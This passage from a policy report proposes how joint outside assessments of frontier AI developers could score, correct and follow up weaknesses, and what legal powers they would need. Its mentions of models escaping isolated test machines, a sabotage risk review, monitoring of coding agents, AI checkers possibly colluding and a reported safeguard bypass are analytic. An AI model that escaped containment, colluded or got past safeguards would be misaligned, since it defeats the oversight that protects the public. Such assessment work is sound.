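EleutherAI, a non-profit that develops open models, made a similar objection to another scorecard, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. It argued that the format encourages people to optimise for the score, and that the weights favour things companies can fix on paper without real change. The Future of Life Institute's website advises companies on how to "improve their future scores with relatively modest effort". It is fine to recommend easy improvements first, but a developer that wants to look good will stop there unless the harder criteria carry more weight or have minimum scores.

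Exact ranks also exaggerate small differences. Z.ai is fifth in the Index with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them changed a D to a D+, the company's overall score would rise by 0.3/4/6 = 0.0125, which is more than the gap between the two companies.

The greatest danger in ranking developers after a joint assessment is that those who are more open will be put at a disadvantage. The Future of Life Institute can grade a company that ignores its survey, but assessors need Northmoor's consent to read its logs. With that access, they will find weaknesses that no public document mentions. If Northmoor then ranks below a rival that refused access and was rated on its published policies, its executives will conclude that they should have refused too, and other developers will notice.

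The first joint assessments should publish each developer's score on each criterion and list the minimums it missed, but give no overall rank. Journalists will probably calculate averages anyway, so the organisers should print the range of reviewers' scores next to each score and group developers whose results are too close to distinguish. Companies that refuse access should be listed in a separate table, with the date they refused and only the policy scores that public documents support. Their practice scores should be marked "not shown", so that readers do not mistake a well-written policy for good practice.

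## Helping developers correct weaknesses and checking the result

When the assessors give Northmoor 2 out of 4 for isolating its test machines, its managers learn that they have a problem but not what to change, so the assessors and the company agree on a corrective action plan. For each weakness, the plan lists the cause, the action, the person responsible, the deadline and the evidence that will show the repair works. The White House accord makes an internal team and a board committee responsible for ensuring that repairs happen, and both would need such a plan to notice that a repair was late.

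### From a first finding to a new rating

Eight of Northmoor's 30 tests had no confirmed isolation check, and in one of them the machine could reach the internet through an internal server. Northmoor will probably offer to close that connection and remind its engineers that the check is required. It should close the connection at once, but the reminder is unlikely to help because the engineers already know the rule. One of them told the assessors that her team skips the check when a release is close.

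Suppose the assessors look further and find that six of the eight tests took place in the week before a release. The check takes 40 minutes by hand, and the software starts a test whether or not anyone has done it. The cause is then a slow check that nothing enforces. A plan dated 2 March might look like this:

| Cause | Action | Owner | Deadline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An internal server has a route to the internet | Close the route | Head of infrastructure | 4 March | Assessors try to reach the internet from a test machine and fail |
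| Staff skip the check before releases | Have a second engineer sign each check until the software enforces it | Release manager | 9 March | Signed forms that match the network settings |
| Nobody knows whether models used the route in earlier tests | Search a year of server logs | Head of security | 30 April | The logs, the search method and anything it found |
| Tests start without a check | Make the launch software block a test until an automatic probe confirms isolation | Head of research engineering | 30 June | Assessors try to start a test on a connected machine and fail |

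Each owner is one person with the authority to do the work. A plan that named "the safety team" could fail because that team doesn't control the launch software. The evidence has to come from a trial or a record, because otherwise Northmoor could complete an item by circulating a memo.

On 30 June the block works on two of Northmoor's three computing clusters. The third runs older software, and the people who maintain it have been busy with a release. The access agreement should already set a rule for delays, because Northmoor has little reason to accept a strict one once it is late. A reasonable rule would allow one extension if the company asks before the deadline, explains the delay and offers a temporary safeguard. Northmoor asks on 20 June and promises to run no hacking tests on the third cluster in the meantime. The assessors agree to 31 August, and their public list of corrections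 shows both dates. If Northmoor had not asked, the assessors would have told the board committee on 1 July and published the missed deadline 30 days later.

The practice score stays at 2 during the delay because it describes what staff do in tests, and they may be doing better by hand. The assessors should report lateness separately, as the share of corrections the company finished on time.

Northmoor finishes on 29 August, but the assessors wait until December to return so they can see how the block works during a release. Northmoor ran 150 hacking tests from September to November. The assessors read the records of all 20 that fell just before a release and 40 chosen at random from the rest. They find confirmed isolation in 59 of the 60. In the other case, an engineer used an emergency override two days before a release. The practice score rises to 3, which requires at least 90 percent,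 and the assessors record the override as a new finding.

A smaller follow-up could easily have misled the assessors. If staff were still skipping the check in 8 tests out of 30, five randomly chosen records would all be clean about 21 percent of the time (0.733^5). Luck is not a plausible explanation for 60 clean records. The assessors should also compare the test archive with the computing bills again, in case engineers have moved urgent tests to machines that don't have the block.

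Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low after finding a gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap, which was on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. Anthropic's February risk report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it now considers other unknown gaps more likely than before. Switching on the filters would correct only the gap that Anthropic found. To address the cause, the company would need a complete list of the ways people can reach its models, and somebody to keep it up to date.

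### What OpenAI did with METR's advice

The most detailed public record of a developer responding to outside recommendations concerns gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone can download it and train it further, and OpenAI can't withdraw it. Before the release, OpenAI therefore trained versions to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity, to see whether an attacker could push the model over the company's "High" threshold. It asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. OpenAI said it didn't ask them to repeat the experiments because few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise to do so.

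METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so this one result could decide whether a model counted as "High".

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did | METR's verdict |
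|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA results are robust | Fixed a version that overestimated performance and reran all the models | Implemented |
| Train the model on data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors | Implemented |
| Show how results improve with more computing at test time, in biology and cybersecurity | Published this for one evaluation | Implemented |
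| Define the money, skill and data that a low-resource attacker would have | Defined them in its paper | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse | Implemented |
| Publish and justify clear criteria for "High" | Explained why it uses ProtocolQA, but published no criteria | Partly addressed |

The third verdict looks generous, since METR had asked for results in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists plots for both among the completed items. The last recommendation matters most. OpenAI first told METR that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach "High" even after the hostile training, but outsiders still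 can't check that conclusion against the thresholds.

The totals are also hard to reconcile. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as incorporated, but METR's own table adds up to eight. According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, 12 of them urgent, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine urgent ones. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other reviewers made only five, too few to include the six urgent ones that did not come from METR. Overlapping recommendations could explain the difference, but outsiders cannot trace them. In a joint assessment, each recommendation should have a number, and the reviewers and the developer should record its status in one shared list.

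OpenAI explained why it declined three urgent recommendations, which is good practice because readers can judge the reasons. One recommendation was to remove ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because it provided a safety signal that no other test did. METR, however, had asked OpenAI to make the same test more robust. Reviewers who work jointly should settle such differences before they submit their advice, or at least tell the developer that they disagree. Otherwise the developer can pick whichever recommendation is easier.

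The share of recommendations that OpenAI adopted also depends on what it let the reviewers propose. They could recommend only things that OpenAI could do within 14 business days, and the final guidelines covered tests but not safeguards. METR suggested one safeguard anyway, as a low priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it. Nobody knows what the reviewers would have recommended if the limit had been three months. Such a short limit is a poor fit for an irreversible release, though it is understandable for a product launch.

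OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's account. METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft to show what changed in response to its advice on thresholds. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it treats drafts as confidential. METR's conclusions stayed the same. But a follow-up review depends on comparing a developer's work before and after changes, so an access agreement should allow assessors to publish that comparison.

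### What happened after the 2026 reviews

On 25 February, METR sent Anthropic a draft review of the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists nine objections that METR dropped after this revision: two significant, six minor, and one that private correspondence had already partly settled. In one of the significant objections, METR had wanted clearer claims about which abilities a model needs for sabotage, preferably claims that a test could disprove.

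A company can make these corrections to an argument by editing a document, but METR's recommendations about practice take longer to carry out. METR advised Anthropic to monitor close to 100 percent of its internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, instead of 10 percent. It also recommended using several different AI models, and ideally people, to check whether training tasks reward the pursuit of power, because a single model might miss something or collude. The review includes no deadline or responsible person for either recommendation. Less than five months earlier, in its first review of this kind, METR (2025) had recommended better incident tracking, more tests and filtering of training data. The 2026 review has no section on what happened to that advice.

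METR's two-version review in May could lead readers to mistake an expected correction for a finished one. In the updated version, METR dropped its objection to the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey because it expected Anthropic to correct the count, and promised a further review if the published change materially affected its opinion. This was a sensible way to avoid delaying publication, but assessors should mark such items "promised" until they have seen the change.

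METR found in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish then promised an analysis of Anthropic's own and new safety and security measures "in the coming weeks". No assessor could call that promise overdue, because it doesn't specify a date or the measures.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times since October 2025, according to METR's list of updates, and it could use the next review to check what the company did in response to the earlier ones. That would need little extra access. METR said its separate exercise with four developers in early 2026 "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

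### Who needs help, and with what

Some developers fail a criterion because they don't know how to meet it. Technical assistance for them can take several forms:

- **Shared tests.** An assessor could give every developer the same small program that tries to reach the internet from a test machine. Each company could run it before every test instead of designing its own.
- **Security advice.** In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which a staff member attacked some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A smaller company would probably learn even more from such an exercise.
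- **Training.** Engineers can practise on an old case, such as deciding whether a set of logs proves isolation. They then know what to record before an assessor asks for it.
- **Help with a framework.** METR has supported AI companies in developing their safety policies, according to its November 2025 progress report. An adviser can explain what other companies do, and make sure that each promise has an owner and a way to check it.

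OpenAI and Anthropic need this help less than most developers. They have large safety teams and scored highest in SaferAI's rating of safety frameworks. A company with 60 employees may have nobody whose main job is security, and a plan with 40 corrections would overwhelm it. The assessors should help it choose the five corrections that prevent the most harm and give it longer to do the rest. But the danger of its models, not the size of its staff, should determine what it has to finish before a release.

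Developers that release model weights need help for a different reason, which is that they have to make corrections before release to protect the public. Northmoor can repair a safeguard on a model that runs on its own servers, even after the release. If it publishes the weights, copies without the repair will stay in circulation. The most relevant test is hostile retraining like OpenAI's, which OpenAI considers impractical for most outsiders. Yet strong open models come from many companies. OpenAI found that two Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came close to its hostile version of gpt-oss on most biology tests.

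A government institute or a consortium could run the hostile retraining for smaller developers and give them the results. This is safer than publishing the method in full, because instructions for making a model as dangerous as possible would also help an attacker. Developers would have to hand over their models before release, and some will refuse to send them to a foreign government or a rival. More of them might accept a non-profit with rented computing power, though it would need people who know how to do this work.

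### Advising a company and then judging it

An assessor who helped write Northmoor's isolation procedure has a reason to find that it works. This conflict can exist even if the advice was unpaid, because people dislike reporting that their own idea failed. The risk of bias grows with the amount of work the assessor contributed. For example, METR recommended that Anthropic's staff survey include an answer option such as "less than 1 percent chance". If Anthropic adopts this, METR can still judge the next survey fairly, because the advice is public and concerns only one answer. Someone else should judge the survey if METR designed all of it.

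| Remedy | What it achieves | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers know about the earlier advice | The adviser still wants the advice to look good | Very low |
| Separate teams in one organisation | Nobody judges their own work | Both teams share managers, income and a reputation | Enough staff for two teams |
| Separate organisations | The judge has no stake in the advice | The two may go easy on each other if they often work together | A second organisation has to learn how the company works |

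If assessors give a developer more help than a recommendation, disclosing it is not enough, because a reader who knows about a bias still can't tell how much it changed the score. Separate teams suit a large accounting firm better than a non-profit with a few dozen technical staff. For Northmoor, the assessors could state what a repair must achieve and leave the design to the company or to another organisation. The second organisation that checks the most important criteria could then do the follow-up review, if it gave no advice on them. Anyone who designs a repair could stay out of rating it for, say, two years.

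Commercial ties make the conflict worse. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial independence among the things an evaluator needs. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a valuable partnership to lose. In a joint assessment, its experience would be more useful for helping companies fix weaknesses than for rating them.

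### Three joint reviews of countries

International organisations have combined review, advice and follow-up for decades. The closest examples concern banks, money laundering and epidemics.

| | Financial Sector Assessment Program | FATF mutual evaluation | Joint External Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Stress tests, and international standards such as the Basel principles for supervising banks | 40 recommendations on money laundering and terrorist financing, plus results in 11 areas | Abilities that countries need under the International Health Regulations, in 19 areas |
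| Team | IMF and World Bank staff with outside experts; the IMF alone in advanced economies | Trained experts from other countries and observer organisations | Experts from other countries, the World Health Organization and its partners |
| Assistance | Advice and technical help from both institutions | Training for the country's officials before the review | Help with a national action plan |
| Follow-up | The IMF's regular consultations with the country, and later assessments | Progress reports, at intervals that depend on the results | Progress on the plan, and a new evaluation some years later |
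| Penalty for inaction | None directly | A public warning, and possibly a place on the grey or black list | None |

The IMF and the World Bank began the financial programme in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. Participation was voluntary for all countries until 2010, when the IMF made part of the assessment mandatory for 25 economies with large and closely connected financial sectors. The health evaluation, which began in 2016, is voluntary. The country scores itself first, then the visiting team discusses the evidence with the country's officials and agrees with them on scores from 1 to 5. This cooperation makes it easier for a health ministry to admit a weakness, but also gives it some influence over the result.

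The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, is much stricter. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, an assessed country has to prove that its measures work and has no say in who assesses it. A full evaluation takes up to 18 months. The country can comment on the draft and meet the assessors face to face, but the assessors decide on the text and the ratings they propose. At the meeting that adopts the report, the other members can overrule the assessors only by consensus, and the assessed country has no vote. Northmoor's organisers could copy most of these rules without legal power if the company agreed to them in advance.

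### Did the reviews improve anything?

The financial programme did badly before the crisis of 2008. The United States, where the crisis began, had not yet had an assessment. In Ireland, a 2006 update described the outlook for the financial system as positive, two years before the government had to guarantee the banks' debts. In Iceland, a 2008 update reported that stress tests suggested the banking system was resilient, and the three largest banks collapsed that October. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (2011), in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, blamed groupthink, among other things, for the IMF's failure to give clear warnings.

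Such cases don't show whether the assessments helped elsewhere, because avoided crises are hard to count. *Basel Core Principles and Bank Soundness* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2011) compared the programme's ratings of how well countries followed the Basel principles with data on more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. Banks in countries with better ratings were not reliably further from insolvency. Some countries may have adopted stricter rules because their banks were risky, which would hide a real benefit, but the result still gives reason to doubt that a compliance score measures safety.

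COVID-19 tested the health scores in a similar way. Haider and colleagues (2020) found that countries' Joint External Evaluation scores did not correlate with how quickly they detected the disease or how many people died of it. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a larger analysis of 177 countries published in *The Lancet* in 2022, found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections. A country with excellent laboratories and a plan can still do badly if its leaders ignore the plan or people don't follow the advice.

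Part of this result may come from poor data, because countries with better health systems find and record more of their deaths. Many of these countries also have older populations. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for both factors and found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index, a separate rating based on public information, had lower excess mortality. They did not test the Joint External Evaluation, so it is still unclear whether higher scores on that joint review are also associated with lower excess mortality.

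There is better evidence that FATF changes what countries do. They probably respond because inaction costs them money. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than others. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an IMF working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6 percent of its GDP on average. Whether the rules reduce crime is much less certain, because nobody knows how much money criminals launder. FATF's own 2022 review of progress found that countries had improved their laws far more than their results.

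Northmoor's assessors should expect the same pattern. Pressure will raise a company's policy scores first, since a company can change a document in six days. Practice scores will take longer to rise and may never predict incidents well. The organisers should therefore keep each developer's scores and compare them with later incidents. If companies with a 4 for isolation have as many escapes as those with a 2, the criterion is measuring the wrong thing. With half a dozen developers and few incidents, this comparison will be weak for years, but without it nobody would find out whether the scores predict incidents. The organisers will also need to adjust for how hard each company looks for incidents, because a company that searches its past test runs, as Anthropic did this summer, will report more of them than one that never checks.

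### Where a company differs from a country

FATF's main penalty is that banks everywhere treat a listed country as risky, which hurts its economy even if no government imposes a fine. There is no equivalent for AI developers. Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, recommends FATF as a model for international work on AI but accepts that its compliance mechanism doesn't transfer easily. He suggests that governments might limit access to advanced AI, or to the cloud computing behind it, in countries where its use is risky. The G7 would first have to agree much more on policy. The limits would also punish countries rather than companies, and Northmoor may own the cloud computers itself.

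The reviewers' incentives differ too. A French official who assesses Japan's banking rules won't win Japan's customers by doing so, and knows that France will be assessed later. But Northmoor's rivals would gain directly from learning its secrets or from a bad report on it. In this respect, peer reviews in nuclear power and aviation are more like reviews of AI developers. Countries also publish their laws, so assessors can read half of the evidence before they arrive, whereas Northmoor can keep nearly everything private.

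A company can also leave in ways that a country can't. It can end the agreement, sell its models to another firm, or move a risky project to a subsidiary that the plan doesn't cover. The plan should therefore cover the models and the people who work on them wherever the company puts them, and require Northmoor to tell the assessors about any such move.

A developer may release several models in the 18 months that a FATF evaluation can take, and a correction designed for the first may be useless for the last. But Northmoor can change its launch software without legislation, so its assessors can set deadlines of days or weeks, while FATF has to wait for parliaments to act. The assessors can also return after every major release instead of every few years.

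## The legal powers a joint review would need

Northmoor's assessors can come back after every major release only if the company keeps letting them in. A contract can secure much of what a joint review needs, because a company can sign away most of its rights to refuse. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and the penalty for breaking it is often small.

| Task | What a contract can supply | What needs a statute |
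|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Access to whatever the assessors choose | A duty on companies that won't sign, and on outsiders such as cloud providers |
| Reach models and premises | Laptops, desks and test access | Access against the company's will |
| Question staff | Permission for employees to talk | Answers from people who don't want to give them, including former staff |
| Protect those who speak | A promise not to retaliate | The right to get a job back |
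| Share secrets among assessors | Common confidentiality terms | A defence against competition claims |
| Shield assessors from lawsuits | The developer's promise not to sue | Limits on claims by everyone else |
| Publish | Nearly everything | A minimum that no company can bargain down, and a referee for redactions |
| Order corrections | An agreed plan | A binding order |
| Penalise refusal | Publicity, withdrawal, perhaps a forfeited deposit | Fines |

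### What a contract leaves out

Suppose a developer agrees to hand over its logs and then withholds those for March. The assessors can sue, but a court would normally award them only the money they lost, and a non-profit loses almost nothing financially when some logs are missing. A judge might order the developer to deliver the logs, but perhaps not until a year after the model went on sale. The parties could agree beforehand that the developer forfeits a $10 million deposit if it blocks the review, but American courts generally won't enforce a sum far above the likely loss, because they regard it as a penalty.

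The contract also doesn't bind the cloud company whose bills would reveal a hidden training run, or the engineer who left Northmoor in April. A regulator with subpoena power could compel both to give evidence, and could have people punished for lying to it.

Even a statute can give assessors only limited power to enter buildings. The US Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. Congress is unlikely to give private assessors more power than that. Fining the company for each day it refuses entry would be simpler.

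Northmoor can promise not to dismiss anyone for talking to the assessors. If it breaks the promise, the employee has to bring a private lawsuit and prove why she lost her job, in a country where most employers need no reason to dismiss someone. A statute can require the company to prove it had another reason, and can entitle her to get her job back.

Assessors could face two kinds of lawsuit. Northmoor might sue over a harsh report, but it can agree by contract to give up its right to sue over findings made in good faith, while keeping its right to sue over leaked secrets. The other kind would come from victims of a disaster, who are not bound by that contract. If a model that the assessors called adequately safe later helps someone kill 200 people, the families may sue the assessors as well as Northmoor, and the legal costs alone could bankrupt a small non-profit. Insurance can cover some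 of these costs, but only a statute can limit the claims, and it is much harder to decide whether one should.

The assessors probably shouldn't have the power to order binding corrections, even if a legislature were willing to grant it. American constitutional law limits the authority over companies that Congress can give private bodies without an agency supervising them. The assessors would report what is wrong and what would fix it, and an official would decide whether to order the fix.

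### When rivals agree on standards

A contract cannot protect a joint review from competition law, because the contract itself may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. EU law has a similar ban.

The legal risk depends on what Northmoor and its rivals agree to do. If they publish a common test for whether a machine can reach the internet, hardly anyone could object. If they agree that nobody will release a model until assessors have studied it for 20 days, they are jointly holding back products, and customers could complain. If they also agree to deny chips or cloud computing to a developer that fails its review, they are organising a boycott.

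Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled, in effect, that they could not defend the ban by arguing that competition is dangerous. A developer who says that rivals must slow down together because racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument. An older case, *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), is even closer to developers punishing one another. Dress designers refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and ran their own tribunal that could fine members. The Court found this illegal, partly because the guild had set itself up as a private government.

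The White House accord also does not protect its signatories from antitrust liability. When oil companies argued in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that officials had known of their scheme and approved it, the Supreme Court answered that only Congress could grant immunity. This is presumably why lawyers at Crowell & Moring worry about the signatories' regular meetings.

A joint review can avoid most of the danger through its design. The European Commission's guidelines treat a standard as normally lawful if anyone can help write it, the process is transparent, nobody has to follow it and everyone can use it on fair terms. The assessors should therefore write the criteria instead of the developers, and each developer should decide alone whether to take part and when to release a model. The team must also never pass release dates or prices between companies, because rivals can break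 the law by communicating through a shared intermediary.

Existing exemptions are narrow. Roll Call reports that a 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, but that political objections have held up its long-term renewal. The law would help Northmoor warn a rival about an attacker, but it doesn't clearly cover Northmoor's assessors telling a rival's assessors that managers skip isolation checks before a release. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill on collaboration over AI security risks, which the Congressional Record shows borrows the 2015 law's definition of antitrust law. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

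### What the law already provides

| Law or programme | In force | Does it require outside review? | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 and 101 | Developers' duties since 2 August 2025; these powers since 2 August 2026 | No, but the Commission can order it | Documents, model access, corrections, fines |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | No | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
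| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US federal model testing | Through agreements with companies | No | None of its own |

The EU's powers are the strongest. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses to comply or supplies misleading information up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is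 higher.

Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It could appoint people from several organisations and give them the same access, which would be a joint assessment backed by fines. However, the experts would evaluate the model, not the company. They could learn about Northmoor's isolation checks mainly through the Commission's demands for documents, since these articles don't mention entering offices or interviewing staff. The power is also held in reserve for particular cases, while regular outside evaluation comes from the voluntary Code of Practice.

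If a developer in talks with the Commission offers to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 also lets the Commission make that offer binding. Northmoor's corrective action plan, including its owners and deadlines, could therefore become a legal duty without a new rule.

In the United States, most state law on frontier developers requires only publication. As WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) explains, California's SB 53 makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois have since copied it. SB 53 also requires large developers to say how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but a developer could comply by saying that it hardly uses them. California's newer process for validating AI auditors helps settle who is qualified, but does not itself require companies to hire one. Of the three states, only Illinois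 includes safety audits in its law.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people within the company. That list doesn't include outside assessors. Suppose Northmoor's engineer reports that her team skips isolation checks, and has good reason to think this poses a serious danger. The law may protect her if she tells the attorney general, but probably not if she tells an assessor whom Northmoor itself invited in. Lawmakers could fix this by adding a few words, and after OpenAI's dismissals in October it is hard to think of an easier improvement.

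Federal testing remains voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June calls for agencies to set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Under the order's explicit terms, this doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the institute that runs the tests, has a budget of $15 million.

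Calling the whole system "voluntary" is slightly misleading, however. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) recounts that the government issued an export control directive on 12 June that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who hadn't taken part in the earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. So the government can stop a model, but no law requires it to assess the model first or to treat the next company the same way.

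### The proposals side by side

Three proposals are detailed enough to compare with the list of tasks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the company's preferred federal law. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would start with government examiners and bring in private ones later.

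| Task | FRONTIER Act | ARI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | Government inspection; quarterly filings on automated AI research | Annual audits; data on automated AI research for CAISI |
| Models and premises | Access to systems; the company may insist on review at its premises | Government tests, and a standing team that inspects practices | CAISI tests the most capable models before release |
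| Staff | Access to personnel | Left open | Left open |
| Protection for staff | None in the sponsors' summary | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing among assessors | No rule | Regulator compares paired examinations | "Legal certainty" for developers that collaborate on safety |
| Shield for assessors | Broad immunity for licensed verifiers | Limited, and temporary | Left open |
| Publication | Company publishes the report with redactions | Frameworks, test results and risk reports | Company publishes the findings and its response |
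| Corrections | Assessors recommend; binding orders in an emergency | Regulator enforces minimum standards | CAISI recommends |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million for defying an emergency order | Yes, amounts left open | Yes, amounts left open |

### The FRONTIER Act

The bill would assess compliance and adequacy separately, whereas developers' own frameworks tend to blur the two. A "large" developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its published framework. A "very large" one would also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. Both reviews could draw on records, systems and personnel, and the IVO's would explicitly cover models the company uses only internally.

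A verifier would consider a model "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is hard to apply because a verifier who expects AI to cure most cancers within five years could pass almost any model. The Commerce Department would have to make the standard checkable through the minimum requirements it must write under the bill.

The revenue thresholds also leave gaps. To count as very large, a developer needs more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. A company that spent $30 billion on training but earned only $1 billion would not need a licensed verifier, however dangerous its models were. One with less than $50 million in revenue, perhaps because it keeps its best model to itself, would avoid the audit as well. ARI's version avoids this problem by counting only computing power and training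 costs.

Under the bill, a verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, which would make it hard for a company to hide a bad result. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier would have seven days to say whether that response is adequate. If the verifier later learned that its conclusion no longer held, it would have to report this within a week.

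But this procedure doesn't require the company to carry out the recommendations. Northmoor could meet its duty to reply by stating in writing, on time, that it plans to do nothing. The Commerce Department might fix this in the rules it must write on when corrective action is mandatory. Otherwise the government has to wait until the risk is imminent. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but asked for tools to make companies close safety gaps earlier.

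In an emergency, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for a renewable 90 days on a full one. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The order would bind affiliates and successors, so Northmoor couldn't avoid it by moving the model to a subsidiary. Such an order would be the only way a federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which might prevent a repeat of the Fable 5 directive.

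Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model's release, whether to block it. A defender can answer that the bill's repeated assessments would cover models already in internal use, for which a release decision comes too late. I think no single assessment date suits every risk. Sexton also partly accepts a practical reply, that government agencies can take years to approve products and an administration could abuse a veto over releases.

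A law could both require regular assessments and bar the release of a model while a serious finding remains unresolved.

The fines may be too small to stop a rich company from hiding something that could delay a major release. Suppose Northmoor has annual revenue of $40 billion and refuses to hand over its logs for 100 days. At $1 million a day, it would owe $100 million, or 0.25 percent of that revenue, though prosecutors might count several violations. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.2 billion.

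For a joint review, the bill's more serious gaps concern the assessors. It has no rule that would let the verifier at one developer warn the verifier at another. It does allow a second opinion, since a verifier may subcontract parts of the work and the government may order a further assessment to reproduce a finding. The earlier June draft, the Great American AI Act, included a ban on retaliating against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors' summary of the July bill lists no such ban.

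The developer would publish each report and choose what to redact, within a fixed list of grounds. The Commerce Department or an attorney general can challenge a redaction as too broad, but the bill does not let the verifier do so. METR's agreement with Anthropic is better on this point because it lets METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The law would also take a while to have any effect. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. Even if the department licensed a verifier that same day, very large developers would have until 28 August 2028 to hire one.

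The bill probably won't pass in its present form. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on audits and incident reporting, while Democrats, who take over Congress in January, mostly want federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that Trahan has released a summary of the new version but no full text.

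### Would licensed verifiers compete to be lenient?

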